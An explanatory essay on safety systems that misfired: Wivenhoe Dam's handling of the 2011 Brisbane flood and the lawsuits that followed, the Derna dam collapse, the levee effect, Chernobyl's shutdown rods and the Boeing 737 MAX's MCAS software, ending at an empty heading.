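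The water passed that level by the morning of 6 January. The engineers put off releases because Lockyer Creek was rising and they wanted to keep a rural bridge open. They opened the gates on the afternoon of 7 January. Two days later they were releasing about 1,400 cubic metres per second, still low enough to spare the remaining bridges. That morning's forecast was for 40 to 60 millimetres of rain over the next 24 hours, but more than 140 fell.

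At 8 a.m. on 10 January, water was entering the reservoir at 10,095 cubic metres per second. At noon, the engineers were releasing 2,053 cubic metres per second. A Brisbane City Council manager had told them early that morning that even a flow of 3,500 in the city would damage homes, and they had stopped opening the gates further for about five hours.

The inflow fell that evening, then rose to a higher peak of 11,561 on the afternoon of 11 January. By then the engineers had given up on protecting the city. According to the case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, they moved to W4 at 8 a.m. that day. Between 10 a.m. and 7 p.m. they raised the release from 3,500 to 7,464, and the water stopped rising 73 centimetres short of the first fuse plug. The flow at Moggill peaked on 12 January at about 10,700.

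### What the dam did to the flood

Wivenhoe's peak release was about 35 per cent lower than its peak inflow, but the released water might still have met the flow from the tributaries at a worse time than the natural flood would have. Only a simulation can rule that out. Seqwater commissioned one from the consulting engineers Sinclair Knight Merz, whose *Joint Calibration of a Hydrologic and Hydrodynamic Model* (2011) estimates that the flood in central Brisbane would have been 1.2 metres higher without Wivenhoe, and 1.9 metres higher without either Wivenhoe or Somerset, a smaller dam upstream.

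The case study attributes a larger estimate to the same firm, that the dams cut flood depths in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 metres. Seqwater's earlier modelling gave reductions of 1.9 metres for Wivenhoe and 2.5 metres for both dams. All of these estimates show a substantial benefit, though its exact size is uncertain. Consultants to the public inquiry found significant faults in the first version of the Sinclair Knight Merz model, which the firm then revised.

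In *Review of Hydraulic Modelling* (2011), those consultants, Babister, Gray and Hardwick Jones, used the revised model to test other ways of running the dam. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Case | Peak in central Brisbane, compared with what happened |
|---|---|
| Neither dam exists | 1.9 m higher |
| Wivenhoe does not exist | 1.2 m higher |
| Engineers switch to W4 16 hours earlier | Between 0.3 m higher and 0.1 m lower |
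| Drinking-water supply starts at 75% full | 0.3 m lower |
| Engineers release the most that W3 allows | 0.3 m lower |
| Engineers know every inflow in advance | 0.4 m lower |
| Wivenhoe releases nothing | 2.0 m lower |

The last case was impossible because the reservoir did not have enough room. Even in that case, the tributaries alone would have pushed the river past the level at which it damages the city. At Moggill, nearer the dam, better operation would have made more difference, and engineers with perfect knowledge could have lowered the peak by 0.9 metres.

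Babister and his co-authors concluded that the engineers had achieved "close to the best possible mitigation result", given what they knew and what the manual allowed. To reach the maximum release under W3, for example, they would have had to release about 1,800 cubic metres per second by the start of 9 January. That roughly equalled the highest inflow so far, and Seqwater's models, with or without the forecast rain, showed that the inflow had already peaked. In a smaller flood, releases that large would probably have done more harm than good.

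This defends the engineers more than the dam's manual, which was itself part of the safeguard. Babister and colleagues criticised the abrupt switch from a strict limit on releases under W3 to no limit under W4. They wanted Seqwater to consider a target for Moggill that would rise in steps as the reservoir filled.

In their 75 per cent case, the reservoir would have started with less drinking water and more space for the flood, but it would have used about 70 per cent of that extra space by early afternoon on 10 January, before the second and larger peak. The manual tied releases to fixed water levels, so the engineers would have released less at first if the reservoir had started lower. The extra space would have helped more if Seqwater had also lowered the levels at which W1 and W2 began. As in the small reservoir, much of the benefit depends on saving space for the largest inflows.

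### The inquiry and the courts

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry (2012) found that the engineers had not complied with the manual between 8 and 9 January. In their own report on the flood, the engineers wrote that they had moved straight from W1 to W3 at 8 a.m. on 8 January, but the records from those days did not support this. The Commission concluded that they had not thought of leaving W1 until the afternoon of 9 January, and that their report was a reconstruction of what they should have done.

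Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission then examined whether the engineers had lied about it, and found no evidence of an offence. The manual contradicted itself. Under its flowchart, engineers were to use W2 if they expected moderate flows downstream, but the definition of W2, four pages later, also required them to keep the flow below its natural peaks. On 8 January those peaks were 530 and 770 cubic metres per second, and the dam was already releasing 940. Following that definition literally would have meant cutting releases while the reservoir was rising. An engineer who followed only the flowchart could honestly have believed he was in W2.

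Neither finding settles whether the breach made the flood worse. Flood victims took that question to court and won in 2019, when the Supreme Court of New South Wales held in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* that the engineers had been negligent. The case covered about 6,870 people and businesses.

The judge mainly criticised the dam's operators for ignoring rainfall forecasts. The manual told them to use the best forecasts to predict how high the water would rise, but they based their releases only on rain that had already fallen and planned just 12 to 15 hours ahead. In effect, they assumed that no more rain would fall above the dam. They did allow for rain below it, which gave them a reason to hold water back, but assumed that this rain would soon stop and let them release the stored water later. Each of these assumptions favoured keeping the gates nearly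 closed.

The judge also found that the engineers had put bridges ahead of the city, contrary to the manual's order of priorities. During the flood they never chose a release that submerged a bridge. He accepted three of the ten alternative operations that the victims' expert, the American engineer Ronald Christensen, had simulated. In the main one, the engineers continued to release water from 2 January.

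Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the state's Court of Appeal ruled in its favour. One reason was a Queensland law that protects public authorities unless they act so unreasonably that no such authority could think the action reasonable. The trial judge had decided the law did not apply. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* describes the law's test as a lower standard of care than the ordinary one.

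The other reason was that the judges disagreed about how engineers should predict the highest level the water will reach. The trial judge thought the engineers should assume that the gates stay shut. The appeal judges thought the prediction should account for the water that the engineers were already letting out. According to a summary by Maurice Blackburn, the victims' law firm, the appeal judges argued that the first method would push engineers towards stricter strategies even when the city was in no danger. Suppose the reservoir is at 68 metres, forecast rain would add 7 metres, and planned releases would take away 3. The first method gives a peak of 75 metres, which requires W4, while the second gives 72 metres, which keeps the engineers in W2 or W3.

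The appeal judges also accepted the decision to shut the gates on 2 January, because the forecast that day was mild. Once the gates were shut, the ban on releases below 67.25 metres applied. In April 2022, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, according to InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022). The state government and SunWater, which had employed the senior engineer, had by then settled their half of the claim. Omni Bridgeway's *Wivenhoe Dam* confirms that this settlement stood.

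The appeal court decided whether Seqwater had to pay, which depends on what a public authority could reasonably have done. It did not find that the engineers had produced the smallest possible flood. Ford and Gardner report that the best alternative the experts proposed, using only what the engineers knew at the time, would have cut the peak at Moggill from 10,700 to about 8,300 cubic metres per second. That reduction of more than a fifth would have kept some homes dry, but much of the city would still have flooded, because the lower peak was twice the flow at which flooding would begin according to the manual.

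Babister and colleagues and the trial judge disagree most about what the engineers could have known. The consultants thought the forecasts gave too little warning to justify large early releases. The judge thought that they showed a strong possibility of very heavy rain on ground that was already saturated, and that the manual already specified how engineers should handle such uncertainty. Rainfall was generally heavier than forecast, which supports the consultants' doubts about accuracy but also means that acting on the forecasts would have helped.

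Wivenhoe made the flood smaller than it would have been without a dam. But the flood was probably a few tenths of a metre higher in central Brisbane, and more than that upstream, than if the dam's operators had released more water earlier. In November 2014 Seqwater adopted a new release strategy in its manual. According to the Queensland Government's *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*, the strategy came out of a study of many alternatives.

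### The collapse at Derna

Wivenhoe's engineers were willing to flood Brisbane because losing the dam would have been worse. The Libyan port of Derna lost two dams on the night of 10–11 September 2023, when Storm Daniel brought extreme rain to the hills above the city. The embankment dams, built in the 1970s partly to protect Derna from floods, stood in the normally dry valley that runs through the city centre. The water overwhelmed them, and the wave carried whole neighbourhoods into the sea. Thousands of people died, and counts of the dead and missing still differ by many thousands.

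A dam that fails when full adds its stored water to the flood that destroyed it. The two reservoirs could hold about 24 million cubic metres, most of it behind the upper dam. When that dam gave way, its water reached the much smaller lower dam, which could not have stopped it. Just below the dams, the flood's peak was therefore almost certainly higher than it would have been without them. The storm would have caused a serious flood in any case, so the collapse does not account for every death.

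Better upkeep might have changed the outcome. A Libyan state audit in 2021 found that officials had not maintained the dams, although the government had set aside more than $2 million for the work almost a decade earlier. If the dams were too small for such a storm, maintenance alone may not have been enough, and it would have been better to enlarge them, remove them or move people away from the valley floor.

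### The levee effect

Dams and levees, the raised banks that keep a river in its channel, also influence where people build. The American geographer Gilbert White made this argument in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). The United States was spending heavily on flood works, but losses kept growing because people continued to build on flood plains. White wanted governments to also consider measures such as land-use rules, warnings and sturdier buildings. Researchers now use the term "levee effect" for the extra building that protection attracts. The related term "safe-development paradox" describes how making a dangerous place safer can lead to a larger disaster.

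If a town loses $10 million in a flood that comes once in ten years on average, and $20 million in a larger one that comes once in a hundred, its average loss is $1.2 million a year. A levee that stops only the smaller flood reduces this to $0.2 million. Growth behind the levee would cancel the benefit if it raised the loss from the larger flood sixfold, to $120 million.

If the amount of property behind the levee then triples, the average loss rises to $0.6 million, half of what it was before the levee. But the rare flood now costs $60 million instead of $20 million. Property would have to grow sixfold for the average loss to return to its original level. A levee can therefore make the worst disaster larger and still reduce total damage. The new homes and businesses also benefit the people who use them.

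The evidence that levees attract building has improved since White's time. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, compared American flood plains before and after levees were built, and found that urban growth behind the levees sped up and outpaced growth in the surrounding counties. The comparison with nearby land helps because many towns were growing anyway, but it cannot fully separate cause from effect, since governments tend to build levees where they expect growth. In New Orleans, planners of the levees built after a 1965 hurricane counted future development among the project's benefits. Many of the people whose homes flooded during Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lived on land that those levees had opened to development.

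European flood records suggest that the levee effect does not usually outweigh the protection from flood defences. If it did, damage should have risen wherever countries built the most defences. In *Trends in flood losses in Europe over the past 150 years*, Paprotny, Sebastian and colleagues (2018) collected reports of damaging floods in 37 countries since 1870 and adjusted the figures for the growth of population and wealth in places that could flood. The adjusted number of people affected had risen, but deaths had fallen substantially, and financial losses had declined in recent decades. These trends are less certain because old records miss many small floods.

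These results show that floods now do less damage to a given amount of exposed property and kill fewer people out of a given number exposed. Levees explain only part of this, along with better warnings, rescue services and buildings. The adjustment also removes most of the levee effect from the figures. If a levee halves the damage to each house but triples the number of houses, the adjusted loss falls by half while the actual loss rises by half. A full test would have to estimate how many of those houses people would have built without the levee, and where.

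## The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

Opening the gates at Wivenhoe always released water, but the emergency shutdown system at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, could do the opposite of what its operators intended. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, an operator pressed the button that should have stopped reactor 4, and the reactor exploded within ten seconds. Two workers died within hours, and 28 people later died of acute radiation poisoning, according to an extract from David Mosey's book *Reactor Accidents* in Nuclear Engineering International.

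The shutdown system worked under ordinary conditions but became dangerous when operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods from the core. Nobody had told the operators about this danger.

### Reactivity, steam and control rods

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release heat and two or three more neutrons. If an average of exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction continues at a constant rate. Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from this balance. Power grows when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

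*The Accident and the Safety of RBMK-Reactors* (1996), by the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, explains why a small excess of reactivity is manageable and a larger one is not. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons appear at once, but between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent appear after a delay. Suppose the delayed share (β) is 6 in 1,000. If 1,000 atoms split and cause 1,003 more to split, the reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for people or machines to respond. If they cause 1,010 more to split, the immediate neutrons can make the reaction grow by themselves. Power can then multiply within milliseconds, faster than any control rod can move.

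Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, usually boron. Operators push them into the core to lower reactivity and pull them out to raise it.

Reactor 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows up through about 1,660 tubes in a stack of graphite and partly boils on the way. The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. In most power reactors water does this job, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite stays in place, and water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When some of the water turns to steam, more neutrons survive and power rises, which makes more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids" and say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

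At high power, hotter fuel limited this effect by absorbing more neutrons. At low power, a small rise in heat produced much more steam, and the steam effect outweighed the fuel effect. A new RBMK core contained about 240 extra absorbers, and with them losing the water would have lowered reactivity. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel aged, as the designers allowed, and by April 1986 reactor 4 had one left. GRS estimates that boiling away all the water would then have added at least 5β of reactivity.

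### A rod with graphite beneath it

Most of reactor 4's 211 control rods entered the core from above, and nearly all of these had a 4.5-metre graphite section hanging below the absorber. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite kept water from filling the space below the absorber. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so it made each rod more effective at controlling the reaction.

The core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod began to descend, the absorber entered the top of the core and lowered reactivity there, while the graphite displaced the water at the bottom of the channel and raised reactivity there. Engineers call this initial rise in reactivity the positive scram effect, after "scram", a term for an emergency shutdown. The rods moved at 0.4 metres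 per second because they had to push through water in a narrow channel. The graphite therefore took about three seconds to displace the water at the bottom, and the whole rod took 18 seconds to go in.

In a small reactor, the loss of reactivity at the top of the core might have made up for the gain at the bottom, but the RBMK core was so large that its upper and lower halves could behave almost like separate reactors.

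A rod already 1.25 metres into the core had no water left beneath its graphite, and its absorber was deep enough to start working at once. The danger came from lowering many fully withdrawn rods together. If the reaction was also strongest low in the core, GRS puts the number at 130 to 160 rods, depending on the plant.

Operators tracked the rods using the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing power of all the rods in the core as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. A 1991 report by a Soviet nuclear regulator's commission, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, gives post-accident calculations of what a shutdown would do at different margins. The report is an annex to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

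| Margin | Effect of pressing the shutdown button |
|---|---|
| 30 rods | Reactivity falls strongly |
| 15 rods | Reactivity falls by less than 1β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Reactivity is higher than before for the first eight seconds |

The rules required a margin of at least 26 rods in normal operation and an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15. An operator who found a margin of 7 and followed the rule would therefore have inserted all the rods when doing so was most dangerous.

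### The night of the test

The operators were testing another safeguard. If the plant lost outside power, its pumps would have no electricity until the emergency diesel generators started. Engineers hoped that a turbine could keep the pumps running until then as it slowed down. They should have proved that this worked before reactor 4 entered service in December 1983, but earlier tests at the plant had failed.

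| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power from the full 3,200 megawatts of heat |
| 14:00 | The grid controller in Kiev asks for a delay, and the reactor stays at half power for nine hours |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power drops from about 500 to 30 megawatts during a switch between control systems |
| 01:03 | Operators steady the reactor at 200 megawatts, though the plan called for at least 700 |
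| 01:07 | The last of eight cooling pumps starts |
| 01:23:04 | Operators cut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powers begin to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the shutdown button, AZ-5 |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms register that power is above 530 megawatts and rising too fast |
| 01:23:49 | A sensor detects the rupture of a fuel tube |

Nearly all the rods were out because of xenon, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons. It keeps forming in the fuel for hours as iodine from earlier fission decays. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as quickly as it forms, but when power drops it accumulates. After the fall to 30 megawatts, the operators had to pull out many rods to raise power even to 200. The extra pumps then pushed more water through the core, which reduced the steam, so the operators had to withdraw still more rods. The higher flow also left the water close to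 boiling, so a little extra heat would produce a lot of steam.

Later calculations put the margin just before the test at 6 to 8 rods. The operators didn't know this. The computer that worked out the margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test programme, was in the control room. In a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled that the room was quiet and that the foreman gave the order to press the button without any sign of alarm. The test plan included shutting down the reactor. The Soviet commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button at that moment.

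The control rods got about halfway into the core. By then, fuel in the lower core was breaking up and bursting the tubes that held it. The steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, jamming the rods in place.

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators. They did not mention the positive scram effect. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, found the account plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it.

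Foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the surge with steam alone. Some looked for a second mechanism and suggested the control rods, whose effect Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. *The Chernobyl Accident*, better known as INSAG-7, revised the first report to account for this and other new evidence.

Several of the supposed violations turned out not to be violations. Soviet experts had told INSAG that the rules forbade running below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The operators had disconnected the emergency cooling system, but the chief engineer had authorised this, and it had no effect on the explosion. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have followed when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had stated that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but INSAG now thought that it might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds sooner, because it would have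 sent the same rods into the core.

INSAG still partly blamed the operators. They had let the margin fall below its limit, and when they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping it. With so many rods fully withdrawn, a shutdown would have been slow to take effect even without the graphite fault.

Dyatlov, who spent almost four years in prison after the accident, called the reactor's design "the sole reason" for it. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it goes too far, since a crew that stopped the test at half power would probably have shut down safely. But he was right that an operator's mistake should at worst cause an unnecessary shutdown. The Soviet commission also found that an RBMK could reach a similar state without any mistake. If an automatic system reduced the output of a reactor running at full power with a permitted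 margin of 26 rods, xenon could bring the margin below 15 in about an hour, and any shutdown after that might have ended the same way.

### The warning of 1983

Engineers had measured the positive scram effect in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the RBMK's science, warned that a shutdown at half power might add reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In 1984 the design organisation wrote to every plant with an RBMK. It intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.

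Nobody added this limit to the operating instructions, and the designers did not change the rods. INSAG believed many people in the industry had thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The limit might not have been enough anyway, because the Soviet commission calculated that it would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. Changing the rods would have been more reliable. A draft design from 1965 had absorbers and graphite sections whose lengths matched the height of the core, but later versions shortened both.

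Even after the letters, no one explained the problem to the operators. Their instructions described the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. They had no reason to suspect that a low margin could make the shutdown system dangerous, and they assumed that the button would work in any situation. Dyatlov said that if the designers had revealed the fault, "operators would have been rather difficult to find".

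The designers knew little about how the reactor behaved at low power. The commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and no evidence that anyone had checked whether the shutdown system would work in every state the reactor could reach. Operators used the same rods for routine control and for emergencies, so their routine adjustments could disable the emergency function without any visible sign. Perrow warned about this kind of hidden interaction.

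### Did the surge begin before the button?

By 01:23:40 four of the pumps had been slowing for 36 seconds, so less water was passing through the core and more of it was boiling. GRS concluded that a surge was already developing slowly and that the rods intensified it. NIKIET, which had designed the reactor, calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and suggested that something else, such as failing pumps, had contributed.

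The Soviet commission thought pressing the emergency shutdown button started the power surge. It found no sign of rising power beforehand, and Soviet and American calculations showed that the slowing pumps had added very little reactivity. Dyatlov remembered no alarms until after the operator pressed the button. However, the main recording program did not log the reactor's power, so the commission had to infer it from other signals.

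Computer models have not settled what caused the power surge. Three Soviet models all showed reactivity dipping for about a second after the operators pressed the shutdown button, then rising as the reaction shifted to the bottom of the core. But the peak power ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. INSAG judged that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor" and that the truth might never be known. More than a decade later, Mosey still described the cause as a matter of debate.

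How much of the disaster to attribute to the shutdown system depends on which fault started the power surge, although INSAG thought the question hardly mattered because either fault could have destroyed the reactor. If the commission is right, the rods set off the explosion, whereas if GRS is right, they amplified a surge that the steam might have made catastrophic anyway. In both accounts, the rods added reactivity in the seconds when well-designed rods would have removed it. Leaving the button alone would not have been safe for long, because the operators were about to shut the reactor down and would have needed the same rods.

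### Changes to the remaining reactors

Within weeks of the accident, Soviet engineers announced that operators of the other RBMKs would have to keep the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed nearly all the water beneath the graphite. They later replaced the rods with ones that had a longer absorber and left no water column at the bottom. They also added a separate set of 24 fast rods, which travel through gas in channels cooled by only a thin film of water.

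| | April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to insert ordinary rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Time to insert the fast rods | No such rods | Under 2.5 seconds |
| Margin at which operators must shut down | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Normal margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts |
| Reactivity added by losing all the water | About 5β | About 1β |

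The control room now displays the margin, and operators need two keys to bypass the emergency protection. Soviet experts reran their three models with the modified reactor, starting from the conditions of 26 April, and in all three the reactor shut down quickly enough. These runs don't show how much of the improvement came from the new rods, because the engineers had also weakened the steam effect.

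They weakened the steam effect by putting 80 to 90 absorbers back into each core and raising the fuel's share of uranium-235, the readily split form, from 2 to 2.4 per cent to make up for the neutrons the absorbers take. INSAG, which relied on Soviet reports that the work had been done, warned that the richer fuel would help only if plants did not use it to run each load for longer, because older fuel would make the steam effect stronger again.

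## Automatic flight control on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX could lower the aircraft's nose without a command from the crew. The aircraft's designers had studied what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but they misjudged how pilots would respond. On flights from Jakarta in October 2018 and Addis Ababa in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose because of one false sensor reading on each aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people.

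### Angle of attack, stall and trim

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point. Beyond that point, the wing stalls: the air no longer follows the top of the wing, and lift drops sharply. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The horizontal surface at the tail, called the stabiliser, keeps the nose from tipping up or down. Pilots make quick changes by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves two hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. For lasting changes they trim the aircraft, using a thumb switch to tilt the whole stabiliser until the aircraft flies steadily without any force on the column. A cockpit scale on the MAX shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree. At 0 the stabiliser pushes the nose down as far as it can, and higher numbers mean more nose-up trim. If the stabiliser is trimmed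 too far nose-down, a pilot may not be strong enough to hold the nose up with the column.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737, first approved in 1967, sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher than those of earlier models. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushed the nose up. Pilots then needed less force on the control column to raise the nose further, but American rules require that force to increase as an aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS turned the stabiliser slightly nose-down so that pilots had to pull harder.

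Journalists usually called MCAS an "anti-stall system" (e.g. Euronews, 2019). Boeing objected that its purpose was to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, also describes it in terms of handling and column force. The classification matters because devices that prevent stalls have to meet stricter rules. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that MCAS might count as stall protection, depending on how the aircraft behaved without it. According to Code7700, a website for professional pilots, MCAS was needed to persuade the regulator to approve the MAX under the existing 737 certificate. Under either description MCAS was a safeguard, because it was meant to stop pilots from pulling too easily towards a stall.

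### How the software worked

MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were up. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, then moved it back when the angle fell. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

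In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when it detected both a high angle of attack and strong acceleration in a manoeuvre. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the acceleration requirement, so one wrong angle-of-attack reading was now enough to activate MCAS.

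Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switch, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released it, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees again. This limit applied to each activation, and there was no limit on the total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in trim. If the stabiliser starts at 5 units and a pilot restores only 1 unit after each activation, the position goes from 5 to 2.5, back to 3.5, down to 1, back to 2, and then to 0.

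On earlier 737s, pilots could stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. The crew could still cut all power to the trim motor with switches on the centre console.

### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the crash, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly until the crew switched off the trim motor. They flew on and landed safely, but did not report that they had switched it off.

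The aircraft took off again at 06:20 on 29 October with a different crew. The captain's column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. After the crew raised them for the second time, at 06:25, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain countered each activation with the thumb switch and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, while the first officer searched for a checklist and read from it. At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, but didn't tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The stabiliser was then at about 5.4 units.

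| Local time | Event | Position afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | Automatic nose-down trim for 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then 1 second of nose-up trim | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:19 | First officer trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
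| 06:31:36 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 06:31:53 | MCAS activates again, and the recording stops a second later | | |

The first officer pulled back on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, but by then the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

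The previous evening's flight is an unusually close comparison because it was the same aircraft with the same false reading. It remained flyable for the rest of the trip once MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser. The earlier crew did have some advantages: an engineer had told them about the aircraft's problems, and an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit to help. But neither flight was close to a stall, so MCAS had nothing to prevent. Without MCAS, the second crew would still have faced a false stall warning and conflicting instruments, but the stabiliser would not have kept pushing the nose down.

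### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of another MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019), the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. At 08:40:00 local time, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed back only to 2.4, and at 08:40:20 MCAS activated again and moved it to 0.4.

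The crew trimmed up to 2.3 and then switched off the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. A third MCAS command then had no effect. But the stabiliser was still well below its starting position, and the engines remained at take-off thrust. As the aircraft passed its maximum permitted speed, the force of the air on the tail made the stabiliser very hard to move by hand, and the first officer reported that the manual trim wasn't working.

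After more than two minutes of pulling, the crew made two short nose-up inputs with the electric switch, which works only when the motor has power. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabiliser to 1.0. The aircraft dived into the ground. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that all 157 people on board died.

### Relying on the pilot as the backup

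Before the MAX entered service, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would pull back on the column and then trim away the remaining force, all within about four seconds, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS*. On that assumption, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only a "major" failure, one that reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's work. Under the rules, a "catastrophic" rating would have prohibited a design in which one failed sensor could cause the activation, so the assumed reaction time also determined how many sensors MCAS needed.

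KNKT found that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidance but were wrong. Boeing had tested unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the shaking control column and conflicting readings that a bad sensor also produces. Boeing also had some warning. The House committee reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

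The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that no one knows how to automate, which tend to be rare emergencies. An operator who mostly watches a machine gets little practice at controlling it, then has to take over when it is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

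MCAS fits only part of her argument. It operated only when pilots were flying by hand, so reliance on the autopilot does not fully explain their difficulty. The Lion Air pilots could not have practised for an MCAS failure, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. They also had no warning that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but a software error linked it to an optional display that only about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

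### What the regulator delegated and what it knew

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft. The law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of this work on its behalf, and Boeing has had a unit of such employees since 2009. KNKT cites a 2011 audit which found that manufacturer employees had made about 90 per cent of the decisions on whether one new aircraft design met the rules.

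The FAA was supposed to make safety-critical decisions itself, but it relied partly on the manufacturer's descriptions to identify them. A function that could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees did not look critical. In 2020 the inspector general of the US transport department found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the increase to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

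Boeing employees bear some of the blame for this. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022. But the deception doesn't explain why one part of the FAA didn't pass on what it knew to another. The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient".

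After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines in November 2018 to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the trim motor. In December, an internal analysis estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, relying on the same assumption as the original hazard analysis, that nearly all crews would respond correctly. Grounding the fleet in December would have prevented the second crash, which came before the software was finished.

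### Design, crew and maintenance

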